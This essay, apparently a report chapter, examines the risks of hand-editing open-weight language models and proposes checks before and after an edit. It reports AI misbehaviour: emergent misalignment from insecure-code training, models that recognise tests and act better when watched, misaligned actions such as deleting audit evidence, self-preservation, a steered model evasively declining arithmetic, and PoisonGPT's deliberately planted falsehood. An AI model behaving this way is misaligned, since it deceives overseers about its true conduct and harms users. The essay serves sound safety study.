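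An investment newsletter's article, *It's not you, it's your AI*, describes a similar result by Park and colleagues (2026). In each of several open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 4 and Gemma 4, they found a single neuron that could reverse the model's recommendation on a stock or a whole portfolio. They changed only the neuron's activation, not the prompt or the weights. Someone who altered such a neuron for another purpose could change the model's financial advice without noticing.

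Steering the same neuron can also do more harm in one setting than in another. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* used neuron 7515 in layer 9 of Qwen3.5-4B to make a fictional character more guarded. With a push of 0.3 times the stream's typical length, the model's average task-completion rating on six ordinary assistant tasks fell only slightly, from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5.

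When the model was playing the character, the same push sometimes stopped it from answering simple questions. Asked for 9 times 6, it gave the right answer in one of three attempts, while the unsteered model was right in all three. One evasive reply was "Who cares about math". Every number the steered model gave was correct, so the push seems to have made it less likely to answer rather than worse at arithmetic. Three attempts are very few, but a check that used only the assistant tasks would have missed the problem.

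Effects that others have demonstrated may not reproduce in a new setting either. In the same experiments, a catalogued "Second Guesser" neuron made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and one labelled "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. The catalogue's labels came from steering experiments too, but those used different prompts and steering strengths.

### Single weights on which a whole model depends

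Some weight edits do far more damage than their size suggests. Yu and colleagues, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing one particular weight, which they called a super weight, can leave a model with billions of weights unable to write sensible text. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered the model's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

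A super weight is one number in the output vector of a neuron in an early MLP. On certain tokens that neuron becomes extremely active, and the super weight turns its activity into a very large value at one coordinate of the residual stream. That value persists through most of the network. Removing the super weight makes the model give far too much probability to common filler words such as "the".

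In an independent replication on OLMo-1B, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, zeroing one weight in the second layer raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* used a threshold of 1,000 to define collapse. The damaged model continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and soon wrote nothing but "the".

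An editor who has never heard of super weights could still damage one by deleting a direction. Suppose the super weight s is so large that the rest of its neuron's output vector hardly matters. Deleting a unit direction d from the matrix changes it to approximately

s′ = s(1 − dᵢ²),

where dᵢ is the entry of d at the super weight's coordinate. The residual stream of OLMo-1B has 2,048 dimensions, so for a random direction dᵢ² is about 1/2,048 and the super weight loses only 0.05%. But editors usually measure their directions from activations, and a coordinate with very large values can dominate the measurement. If dᵢ is 0.7, the deletion removes about half of the super weight, even if the direction's label mentions only a harmless concept.

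The replication also tested a rank-one repair, which trained changes to one row of the damaged matrix. This lowered perplexity to 25.2, still 45% above the original. The training spread the repair over many weights in the row instead of just restoring the missing number, and the result was almost at right angles to the original row. An atlas of the original model would therefore no longer describe that layer accurately.

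Not every model has such an obvious weak point. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in OLMo, but finds that zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it does no harm on any of three measures. The Qwen model's largest weights are larger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 versus 0.83), so an editor can't identify super weights by size alone. The paper attributes the different outcomes to each model family's pattern of extreme activations. Qwen and Gemma may still have super weights, because a weight of ordinary size could be just as important if it multiplies an extreme activation.

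### Broad traits behind narrow behaviours

A blind edit can also change a model's general character while its writing stays fluent. The best-known evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some answers, the trained model recommended that AI enslave humans.

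A model trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples requested the code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause the change. This suggests that the original training strengthened a general trait, something like a willingness to harm the user, which also affects behaviour outside programming.

A small calculation shows why training might change a broad trait instead of a narrow habit. Suppose the tendency to write insecure code depends on a specific coding habit and on general malice. A change of a in the habit has an effect of a, and a change of b in malice has an effect of 2b. Training needs a total effect of 1:

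a + 2b = 1.

The smallest change that satisfies this, measured by a² + b², is a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Malice then supplies 80% of the effect, and every other behaviour that depends on malice changes too. Gradient training that starts from no change reaches this solution in a linear model, and may tend towards a similar one in a large network. An editor who could tell the two directions apart would set a to 1 and b to 0.

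OpenAI's researchers looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using an SAE to compare the model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several features had grown stronger. The most influential, which they called a "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering with it could make the original model misaligned or reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned one. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

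However, stronger activity in these features does not reliably indicate harmful training. Training open-weight models on bad medical advice strengthened features related to misalignment, but training on good medical advice also strengthened many of them, usually by less. Medical training of any kind may affect these features, or their labels may be too narrow.

A persona vector is a direction that represents a character trait such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes an automated pipeline that generates prompts to bring out the trait and prompts to bring out its opposite, then takes the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. The researchers add the vector to the model's activations to check that the trait appears. They also found that shifts along these vectors during fine-tuning track changes in the traits. Subtracting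 a vector after training reduced the unwanted trait but also made the model less capable, and a permanent edit would preserve this kind of side effect.

Such losses can occur when the same neurons serve both personality and knowledge. *DPN-LE* (2026) studies methods that steer personality traits by changing neurons while the model runs. It finds that existing methods change personality but reduce overall performance, which it attributes to many of the neurons involved also carrying general knowledge. Its alternative compares activations on text that shows a trait strongly with activations on text that shows it weakly, and changes only the neurons that seem exclusive to that trait. This selection depends on the example texts, so a neuron that seems exclusive may have other uses that those texts don't involve.

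The assistant's identity appears to be another broad trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for many characters in several language models. They found that the direction accounting for most of the variation among them, which they called the Assistant Axis, measures how far the model is acting as its usual assistant. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, and stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Steering towards the assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. If many pushes in the Qwen3-8B sweep happened to move the model away from the assistant, that could explain some of the odd identities, but this is only a guess.

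Anthropic's *assistant axis* reports that an axis very similar to this direction already exists in models that haven't yet been trained as assistants, where it is linked to human roles such as therapist, consultant and coach. An editor who changes what looks like a "therapist" direction might therefore also change how readily the model acts as an assistant. Edits and steering can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the editor is trying to change something else.

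### From training to hand-made edits

Emergent misalignment results from training, and a directly calculated weight edit may not have the same effect. Gradient training adjusts any weights that help reduce its error, which can favour a broad trait, as the calculation above shows. ROME instead calculates the weight change that least disturbs a sample of stored values. Its edits can cause other damage, but its formula does not favour a trait such as malice.

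Even a simple edit can have broad harmful effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced broad misalignment in an open-weight model by training a single rank-one change. An editor can write a rank-one change by hand, but a random one is very unlikely to have the same effect, because training selected those particular directions. The greater risk is that an editor measures a direction from contrasting examples that differ in a broad trait as well as in the target behaviour, and unknowingly changes both.

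Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also seems to shift a model's activations on unrelated text. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. When they amplified the shift, the model responded to neutral prompts by writing about animals. The researchers warn that narrow training may be a poor stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning, which covers a wider range of text. Narrow training may also exaggerate the risk of an edit that acts only when a specific neuron is active.

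In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models misaligned through training showed far more misalignment on some evaluation questions than on others. A model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted its score on that question afterwards. The shifts in activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts also overlapped moderately to strongly, which supports the idea of a shared direction. The researchers then tried different learning schedules, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. Someone editing the weights by hand might find one, but would need to know which part of the change from fine-tuning is specific to the task.

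### Suppression mistaken for removal

An edit that only overrides an answer leaves the underlying information in the model, so later changes to the weights can bring the answer back. Suppose earlier layers add 5 points to the score of a dangerous answer, and an edit subtracts 8. The score is now −3, so the answer never appears. If later training halves the strength of the edit, the score rises to +1 and the answer can return, even though nobody has taught it to the model again. If the edit had removed the original 5 points instead, weakening it a little would have restored much less.

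In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They used unlearning methods to suppress a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them, and asked it about the others. The facts were independent, so the model could not work out one from another, and any improvement on the facts left out of fine-tuning had to come from information still in the weights. For facts learned during pretraining, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

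They also warn that experiments can overestimate how well unlearning works if researchers first plant the facts through extra fine-tuning. The best results in LACUNA may therefore be overestimates, since Boglioni and colleagues had planted the details they removed.

Compressing a model can undo suppression even without any further training. People who share open-weight models often compress them by reducing the precision of the weights, so that the models fit on smaller computers. At four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. If neighbouring values are 0.02 apart and an unlearning method has moved a weight from 0.101 to 0.104, compression rounds both numbers to 0.10 and the change disappears.

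*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested whether unlearning survives compression when the method also tries to preserve a model's other abilities, which encourages small changes to the weights. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after compression to four bits they kept 83%. Larger changes would help the unlearning survive but would also increase the risk of damaging other abilities.

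Most of this evidence concerns unlearning by fine-tuning, not edits written from an atlas. The mechanism should apply to both, since an edit that reverses a feature's output also works by opposing the original information. Removal may still be possible, because the edits that Guo and colleagues made to the layers where the model looked up facts withstood retraining much better than edits chosen by causal tracing. An editor who tests only whether an answer has disappeared can't tell those two kinds of edit apart.

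### Random changes that do almost nothing

Most small random changes to a model have little visible effect, so an unexplained change is not always dangerous. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* compared its chosen neuron with three random neurons from the same layer, using the same strength of push. Three language models rated how distant each reply was, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). The table gives the averages over 27 replies, with the range across the three random neurons.

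| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Chosen neuron | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

Pushing random neurons raised the averages slightly, but much less than pushing the chosen one. It also had no consistent effect on the character's mood during a conversation. When the experimenters reversed the push between messages, the raters judged that a random neuron moved the replies in the planned direction in 7 to 9 of 24 cases and in the opposite direction in 7 to 12. Across the three random neurons, the model still answered the multiplication question correctly in eight of nine attempts.

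Stronger pushes were less safe. At a strength of 0.5 in the negative direction, pushing a random neuron made the replies incoherent, while pushing the chosen neuron did not. The Qwen3-8B sweep used pushes at least that strong, which may be why it produced so many strange replies.

Weight changes show a similar pattern. When Syed trained 1,398 randomly placed weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model's accuracy barely changed. Yu and colleagues removed thousands of large weights with little loss, which is also strong evidence because those changes were neither small nor confined to one neuron.

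High-dimensional geometry explains much of this tolerance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a particular behaviour is sensitive to 10 of them. A random vector has, on average, 10/4,096 of its squared length in those dimensions, so about 5% of its length affects the behaviour. An editor, however, chooses a vector for its effect on the model, so most of its length may lie in dimensions that the model uses heavily. A test of random vectors would then greatly understate the risk of the editor's vector.

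A more informative comparison uses directions that nobody selected but that come from a part of the space the model is known to use. *Personality in weight space*, an informal project on Qwen3.5-4B, sampled 72 directions from the three strongest factors in a collection of personality traits and steered the model with each. Directions that were close together usually had similar effects on personality, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the angle separating two directions and the difference in their effects. A small error in measuring a direction should therefore usually cause a small error in the result. However, 24 of the 72 directions did visible damage, making the model fall into a loop on at least one test prompt.

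### Edited copies that nobody can recall

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot replace a faulty version for everyone at once, as a company running a closed model can, because users have their own copies and can keep running them after the publisher takes the original file down. If someone modifies an edited copy and publishes the result, the new version also carries the first editor's mistakes.

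An edited model could reach a very large number of people. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times by August 2026. Uber Eats has built search and delivery functions on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive has said its customer service chatbot relies heavily on it. Chinese open-weight models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers use many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to more than 45% by June 2026.

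Some companies want to distribute edited versions of open-weight models. Hirundo, an Israeli security company, told CBS News that it had found a way to remove Qwen's bias towards the Chinese government and would publish a "Westernized" copy. Hirundo calls its technique "AI brain surgery", and the claim that it works comes from the company itself.

A model's political attitudes may also be linked to skills that seem unrelated. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, code written by Qwen had 130% more security vulnerabilities when the testers said the project was for the US government. An edit to the model's political answers could reduce that problem, worsen it or have no effect on it. Users of an edited copy would have little reason to check, since its advertised purpose has nothing to do with programming.

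In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated how easily a harmful edit could spread. In *PoisonGPT*, it used ROME to make GPT-J give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. The original and edited models' scores on a standard test of toxic language differed by only 0.1 percentage points. This edit was deliberate, but an accidental fault of the same size would be just as hard for a user to notice.

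Editing an already edited copy can have surprising results even when both editors use the same formula. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B replaced the output weights W of selected neurons with weights W′ whose contribution along the direction u was −5 times the original. If a second person applies the same formula to the repaired file, thinking it is the original, the factor of −5 applies again:

uᵀW″ = −5·uᵀW′ = 25·uᵀW.

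The second edit would therefore leave the model far more prone to repetition than it was before the first repair. Deleting u completely is safer here, because a second deletion would have nothing left to remove. For any other edit, the next editor needs to know exactly which file the earlier changes started from, but a published copy may not include that information.

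## What should be checked before and after an edit

The fourth premise of the case for atlas-guided editing is that tests would reveal any damage. They can do so only if the damage is common enough to show up on the test prompts and the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.

### What a clean test result rules out

Let p be the share of uses in which an edited model fails. The chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

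(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an editor sees no failures in 1,000 prompts, the statistical rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A rate just below that limit would still cause about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million prompts with no failures.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will ask. If an editor makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions ten times each, the test may provide little more information than 100 prompts would, and the limit is then closer to 3%.

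Random prompts can miss damage to rare subjects. Suppose an edit always damages text about tornadoes, as a change to the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe might do, and one use in 10,000 concerns tornadoes. A test of 1,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the damage. An editor whose atlas lists the tornado mode can find it by writing a few prompts about tornadoes. An atlas can therefore help an editor choose tests even if it is a poor guide to choosing edits. But this makes the fourth premise depend partly on the first, because an editor is unlikely to write a test for something the atlas omits.

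### Models that recognise a test

More prompts don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and describe it as verbalised when the model mentions it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of evaluation awareness in open-weight and closed models. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

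Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed directions that seem to represent being in a test. Researchers first gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting audit evidence. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. The researchers then steered against 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and four came from contrasting prompts.

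Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions. By the rule of three, the original result of zero in 100 was consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The steered model exceeded that limit because the rule accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for a change in how the model represents the situation.

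Steering raised the rate of misaligned actions to only a few percent in 50 research-sabotage scenarios and left it at zero in a test about financial crimes. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or that some directions may combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

Later experiments give more reason to be cautious about the cause. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that suppressing random features also increased misaligned behaviour, though less strongly, so some of the increase came from steering itself. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that steering with one direction, which contrasted a test with a conversation, made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude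 Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar increase in cooperation with misuse but little effect on deception.

The Opus 4.6 researchers also used a tool that describes activations in words to check whether the model recognised tests without saying so. In a blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the tool still found fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. An edited model that never mentions being tested may therefore still recognise a test.

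Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the model could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy when asked. The institute says it therefore cannot be confident that good test results represent behaviour in deployment.

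Someone who edits an open-weight model to change how much it flatters users might accidentally change its evaluation awareness, which is how readily it recognises a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B along features related to flattery, and this raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features related to scheming.

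An edit that strengthens a model's evaluation awareness could make the model look safer than it is. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that strengthening evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing that awareness hardly changed the score. An edit with the same side effect would seem to reduce self-preservation by almost 17 percentage points, even if the model behaved as before outside tests.

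Changing the prompt is a simple way to check whether an edit has affected a model's evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model whose output includes a marker when it takes a prompt for a test. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and prompts worked better than steering. An editor can run the same safety tests with and without such a statement on both the original and the edited model. If the edit has changed the gap between the scores with and without the statement, the two models' ordinary safety scores are no longer comparable.

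### A procedure for one edit

The table sets out eight steps in order. Experiments support many of them individually, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intended change and an edit budget | Changing the goal or the limits after seeing the results | Proposal, with published software for part of it |
| 2. Try the change as steering | Saving a mistake in the weights | Published |
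| 3. Push the unit in both directions | Trusting a label that describes activity but not effects | Published |
| 4. Compare with random edits of equal size | Crediting the unit with an effect that any change would have | Published |
| 5. Test related, unrelated and safety behaviours on held-out prompts | Leakage to similar texts, general damage and weaker refusals | Published |
| 6. Compare outputs before and after | Missing small or rare changes | Published for training, proposed for hand edits |
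| 7. Check the atlas and rebuild it where needed | Planning the next edit from an outdated map | Partly published |
| 8. Release in stages, with the original weights and a record | Spreading a fault, or applying an edit to the wrong file | Record published, stages proposed |

### Before saving the edit

An edit budget should state which matrices may change, by how much, and how large a loss is acceptable on each test. Each test needs its own limit because in a combined score, such as WeightBench's, a gain on the target can offset damage elsewhere.

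Software can enforce the part of the budget that concerns the weights. *BrainSurgery* (Barmina, Pirchert et al., 2026) introduces a program that reads a written plan of each change, checks conditions the editor has set, and lists the differences between the old and new files. In the paper's tests, an independent program confirmed all 679 output arrays it compared. Arrays outside the plan matched byte for byte in all 664 comparisons.

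Barmina and colleagues also asked language models to review edited files and the plans behind them. The reviewers rejected every file with a planted defect, but also some correct ones. They did about equally well when reviewing ordinary Python code, so the format did not make faults easier to find. These checks establish that the program carried out the plan, but a file can pass all of them even if the plan reverses the wrong direction.

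The second step is to try the change while the model runs, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did with OmniLearned. The trial should imitate the planned edit as closely as possible. If the edit would replace a neuron's output vector w with w′, the matching intervention is

h′ = h + a(h)·(w′ − w),

where a(h) is the neuron's activation. This reproduces the edit exactly in a model that adds the MLP's output directly to the residual stream. A constant push on every token is a different intervention, and its side effects may be much larger or smaller.

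Next, the editor strengthens and weakens the unit to see whether the behaviour changes in opposite directions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far apart a direction's two sets of examples lie and how well the direction steers, so a clear separation can't replace this test. Testing only one change isn't enough. In the Nemotron result, suppressing awareness had almost no effect, but strengthening it had a large one. A one-sided result doesn't necessarily disqualify a unit, because a behaviour that is already absent can't become rarer.

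The fourth step is to compare the chosen edit with random edits of equal size. Anthropic's experiments used random SAE features or directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These are better controls than directions made of random numbers because they come from parts of the activation space that the model uses.

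With ten random directions as controls, a chosen direction that is no different from them would still have the largest effect one time in 11. An editor needs at least 19 controls to reduce that chance to 5%, and more if the chosen direction was picked as the best of many candidates.

### After saving the edit

Held-out prompts are prompts that the editor did not use to design or select the edit. A language model that makes the edit should not have access to them, because it could otherwise search for a change that passes.

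The prompts should cover related behaviours, unrelated tasks and safety. For related behaviours, the editor can choose texts with a high leakage fraction or texts that an atlas links to the same units. The unrelated tasks should include some in the same format, since Skianis and Likas found interference there that did not appear with ordinary text. Safety tests should measure both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Repeating the tests after four-bit compression and a short round of fine-tuning is also worthwhile, because either can bring back a behaviour that an edit has only suppressed.

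Giving both versions of the model the same prompts makes small changes much easier to detect, because answers that don't change add no noise to the comparison. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 60% to 58%. With separate prompts for each version, an editor needs about 9,500 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. If both versions answer the same prompts, and the edit turns 3% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 800 prompts are enough.

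Rare changes need another method. Anthropic compared training snapshots by amplifying the difference between their outputs. If z is a model's score for a possible next token, the amplified score is

z = z_after + α(z_after − z_before).

For example, suppose an edit raises the odds of a harmful token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 2, the odds rise tenfold twice more, to 1 in 10. The failure then appears within a few dozen prompts, whereas ordinary testing could easily miss it in 1,000.

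When Anthropic applied this method to Sonnet 4.5, the most notable change outside evaluation awareness was greater bluntness. The amplified model sometimes offered a "reality check" when a user made a factual error. Amplification exaggerates changes, so an editor should use it to choose which behaviors to test, then measure their actual rates in the unamplified model.

Atlases can also help compare a model before and after an edit. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ranked SAE features by how much their activity had changed between training checkpoints and inspected the top ones by hand. The same analysis of Sonnet 4.5 had shown that features related to evaluation awareness had become much more active. An editor could compare the original and edited weights the same way, but the ranking would omit any feature missing from the atlas.

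### Whether the old atlas still applies

After an edit, the atlas still describes the original model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied a much larger change than a typical edit, zeroing as many as 60% of the weights in three small models. They then applied Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies of that model. Magnitude pruning, one of their two methods, removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers the usual strength of each weight's input.

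| Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | Variance the SAE fails to explain | Features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2 | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| 30% removed by Wanda | 822 | 1.6% | 10.4 |
| 50% removed by Wanda | 34,020 | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| 50% removed by magnitude | over 1 million | 7.7% | 4.5 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. That advice is doubtful for this model, because at 50% pruning the SAE still reconstructed the activations well even though the model's perplexity shows that it had collapsed. This is possibly because a few very large coordinates supply most of the variance, so an SAE can score well by reproducing those. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the model works or that the labels are still correct.

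The researchers also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and matched their features. After Wanda removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of the original features had a close match. Rare features survived better than common ones, with matches for 85% of the rarest fifth and 35% of the most common fifth.

These survival rates may be too high, because the comparisons between models used a single reference seed and some of the matches may come from a shared starting point. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features by the same measure.

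Zeroing the 100 features that pruning preserved best changed the output about as much as zeroing the 100 it preserved worst, so the features that survived pruning were not more important. But zeroing a feature shifted the output by an average of only 0.27 in the pruned Gemma 3, compared with 0.70 in the original. Causal measurements from an old atlas may therefore be wrong for a changed model, even for features that remain.

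A surgical edit changes far fewer weights than pruning, so most of the atlas should remain accurate. Layers before the edit compute exactly the same activations on any given text. For the edited layer and those after it, a proposed partial rebuild is to run the atlas's stored examples through the edited model, then relabel and retest only the units whose activity has changed.

### Releasing the edited model

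The record of an edit should include the plan, the test results and a checksum of the starting file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. A checksum would prevent someone from applying Astra's Qwen repair to a file that already contains it, because the repaired file would produce a different code.

The editor should also keep a copy of the original weights instead of relying on a formula to undo the change. Barmina and colleagues halved the weights of four models and then doubled them. This restored every weight at 32-bit precision, but it lost information at 16-bit precision because some very small numbers could not be halved exactly.

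Staged release matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because nobody can recall published copies. An editor could first offer the edited model through a hosted service, where they can switch back to the original, and publish the weights later. After 100,000 uses without a failure, the rule of three lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.003%. This assumes that users notice and report failures, which is unlikely for faults such as slightly less secure code.

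### Who is responsible for an edited model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become its provider under the EU's AI Act, and so take on responsibility for the modified model. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, the main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

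A hand edit uses far less compute than these thresholds. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B took 12.2 hours of GPU time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of a common data-centre chip, that is at most 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The lower substitute threshold, 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 750 times higher. This estimate excludes the compute used to run Astra, which is not training compute for the edited model.

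By this criterion, the editor does not take on a model provider's duties, and the original developer's duties cover only the model it released, so neither has to document or test the edit as a model provider. The Act places separate duties on people who build AI systems, and someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for it as its provider. Those rules may not apply to an editor who only publishes a file.

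The guidelines are not binding law. A threshold based on compute makes sense for retraining, where more training usually means a larger change, but it is a poor measure of a hand edit's risk. Zeroing a single weight required almost no computation and made OLMo-1B useless.

### Whether to attempt such edits

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. It argues, in part, that nobody understands how these systems work internally. Applied to weight editing, this argument counts against changing a system whose workings the editor can't explain, and against treating a successful repair as evidence that the system is under control. The rule of three partly supports this, because no practical number of tests can rule out a rare but catastrophic failure.

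The objection is weaker against small edits to models that people already use. Refusing to edit such a model leaves its faults in place, and retraining, the usual alternative, also has effects that are hard to predict. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it became hostile in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's training made Sonnet 4.5 less emotionally expressive than earlier models, which the company says was partly accidental. A hand edit at least has a known formula, and an editor can compare it with random edits of the same size.

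Someone can know the formula for an edit without knowing its effects. Developers who retrain a model usually have more extensive tests than an individual editing a downloaded file. The comparison with retraining supports PauseAI's position as much as it supports editing, since both methods are poorly understood and could be too risky for a powerful system.

A better atlas could also help attackers find directions that make a model unsafe. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to strengthen, and warns that attackers could use steering to make models unsafe with little effort. Withholding atlases would give only limited protection, because attackers can measure directions themselves or fine-tune the model on harmful examples.

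Some faults can be addressed without changing the weights. Turning off Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking mode recovered most of the accuracy that Astra's repair gained, and discarding very soft particles before they reached OmniLearned removed more of its fault than the edit did. Such changes are easier to reverse than an edit and usually easier to test. An edit is easiest to justify when the fault has a local cause, a failed repair would do limited harm, and there is no simple remedy outside the weights. Removing dangerous knowledge meets the third condition but not the second, because one missed route to the knowledge could matter more than thousands of successful tests.
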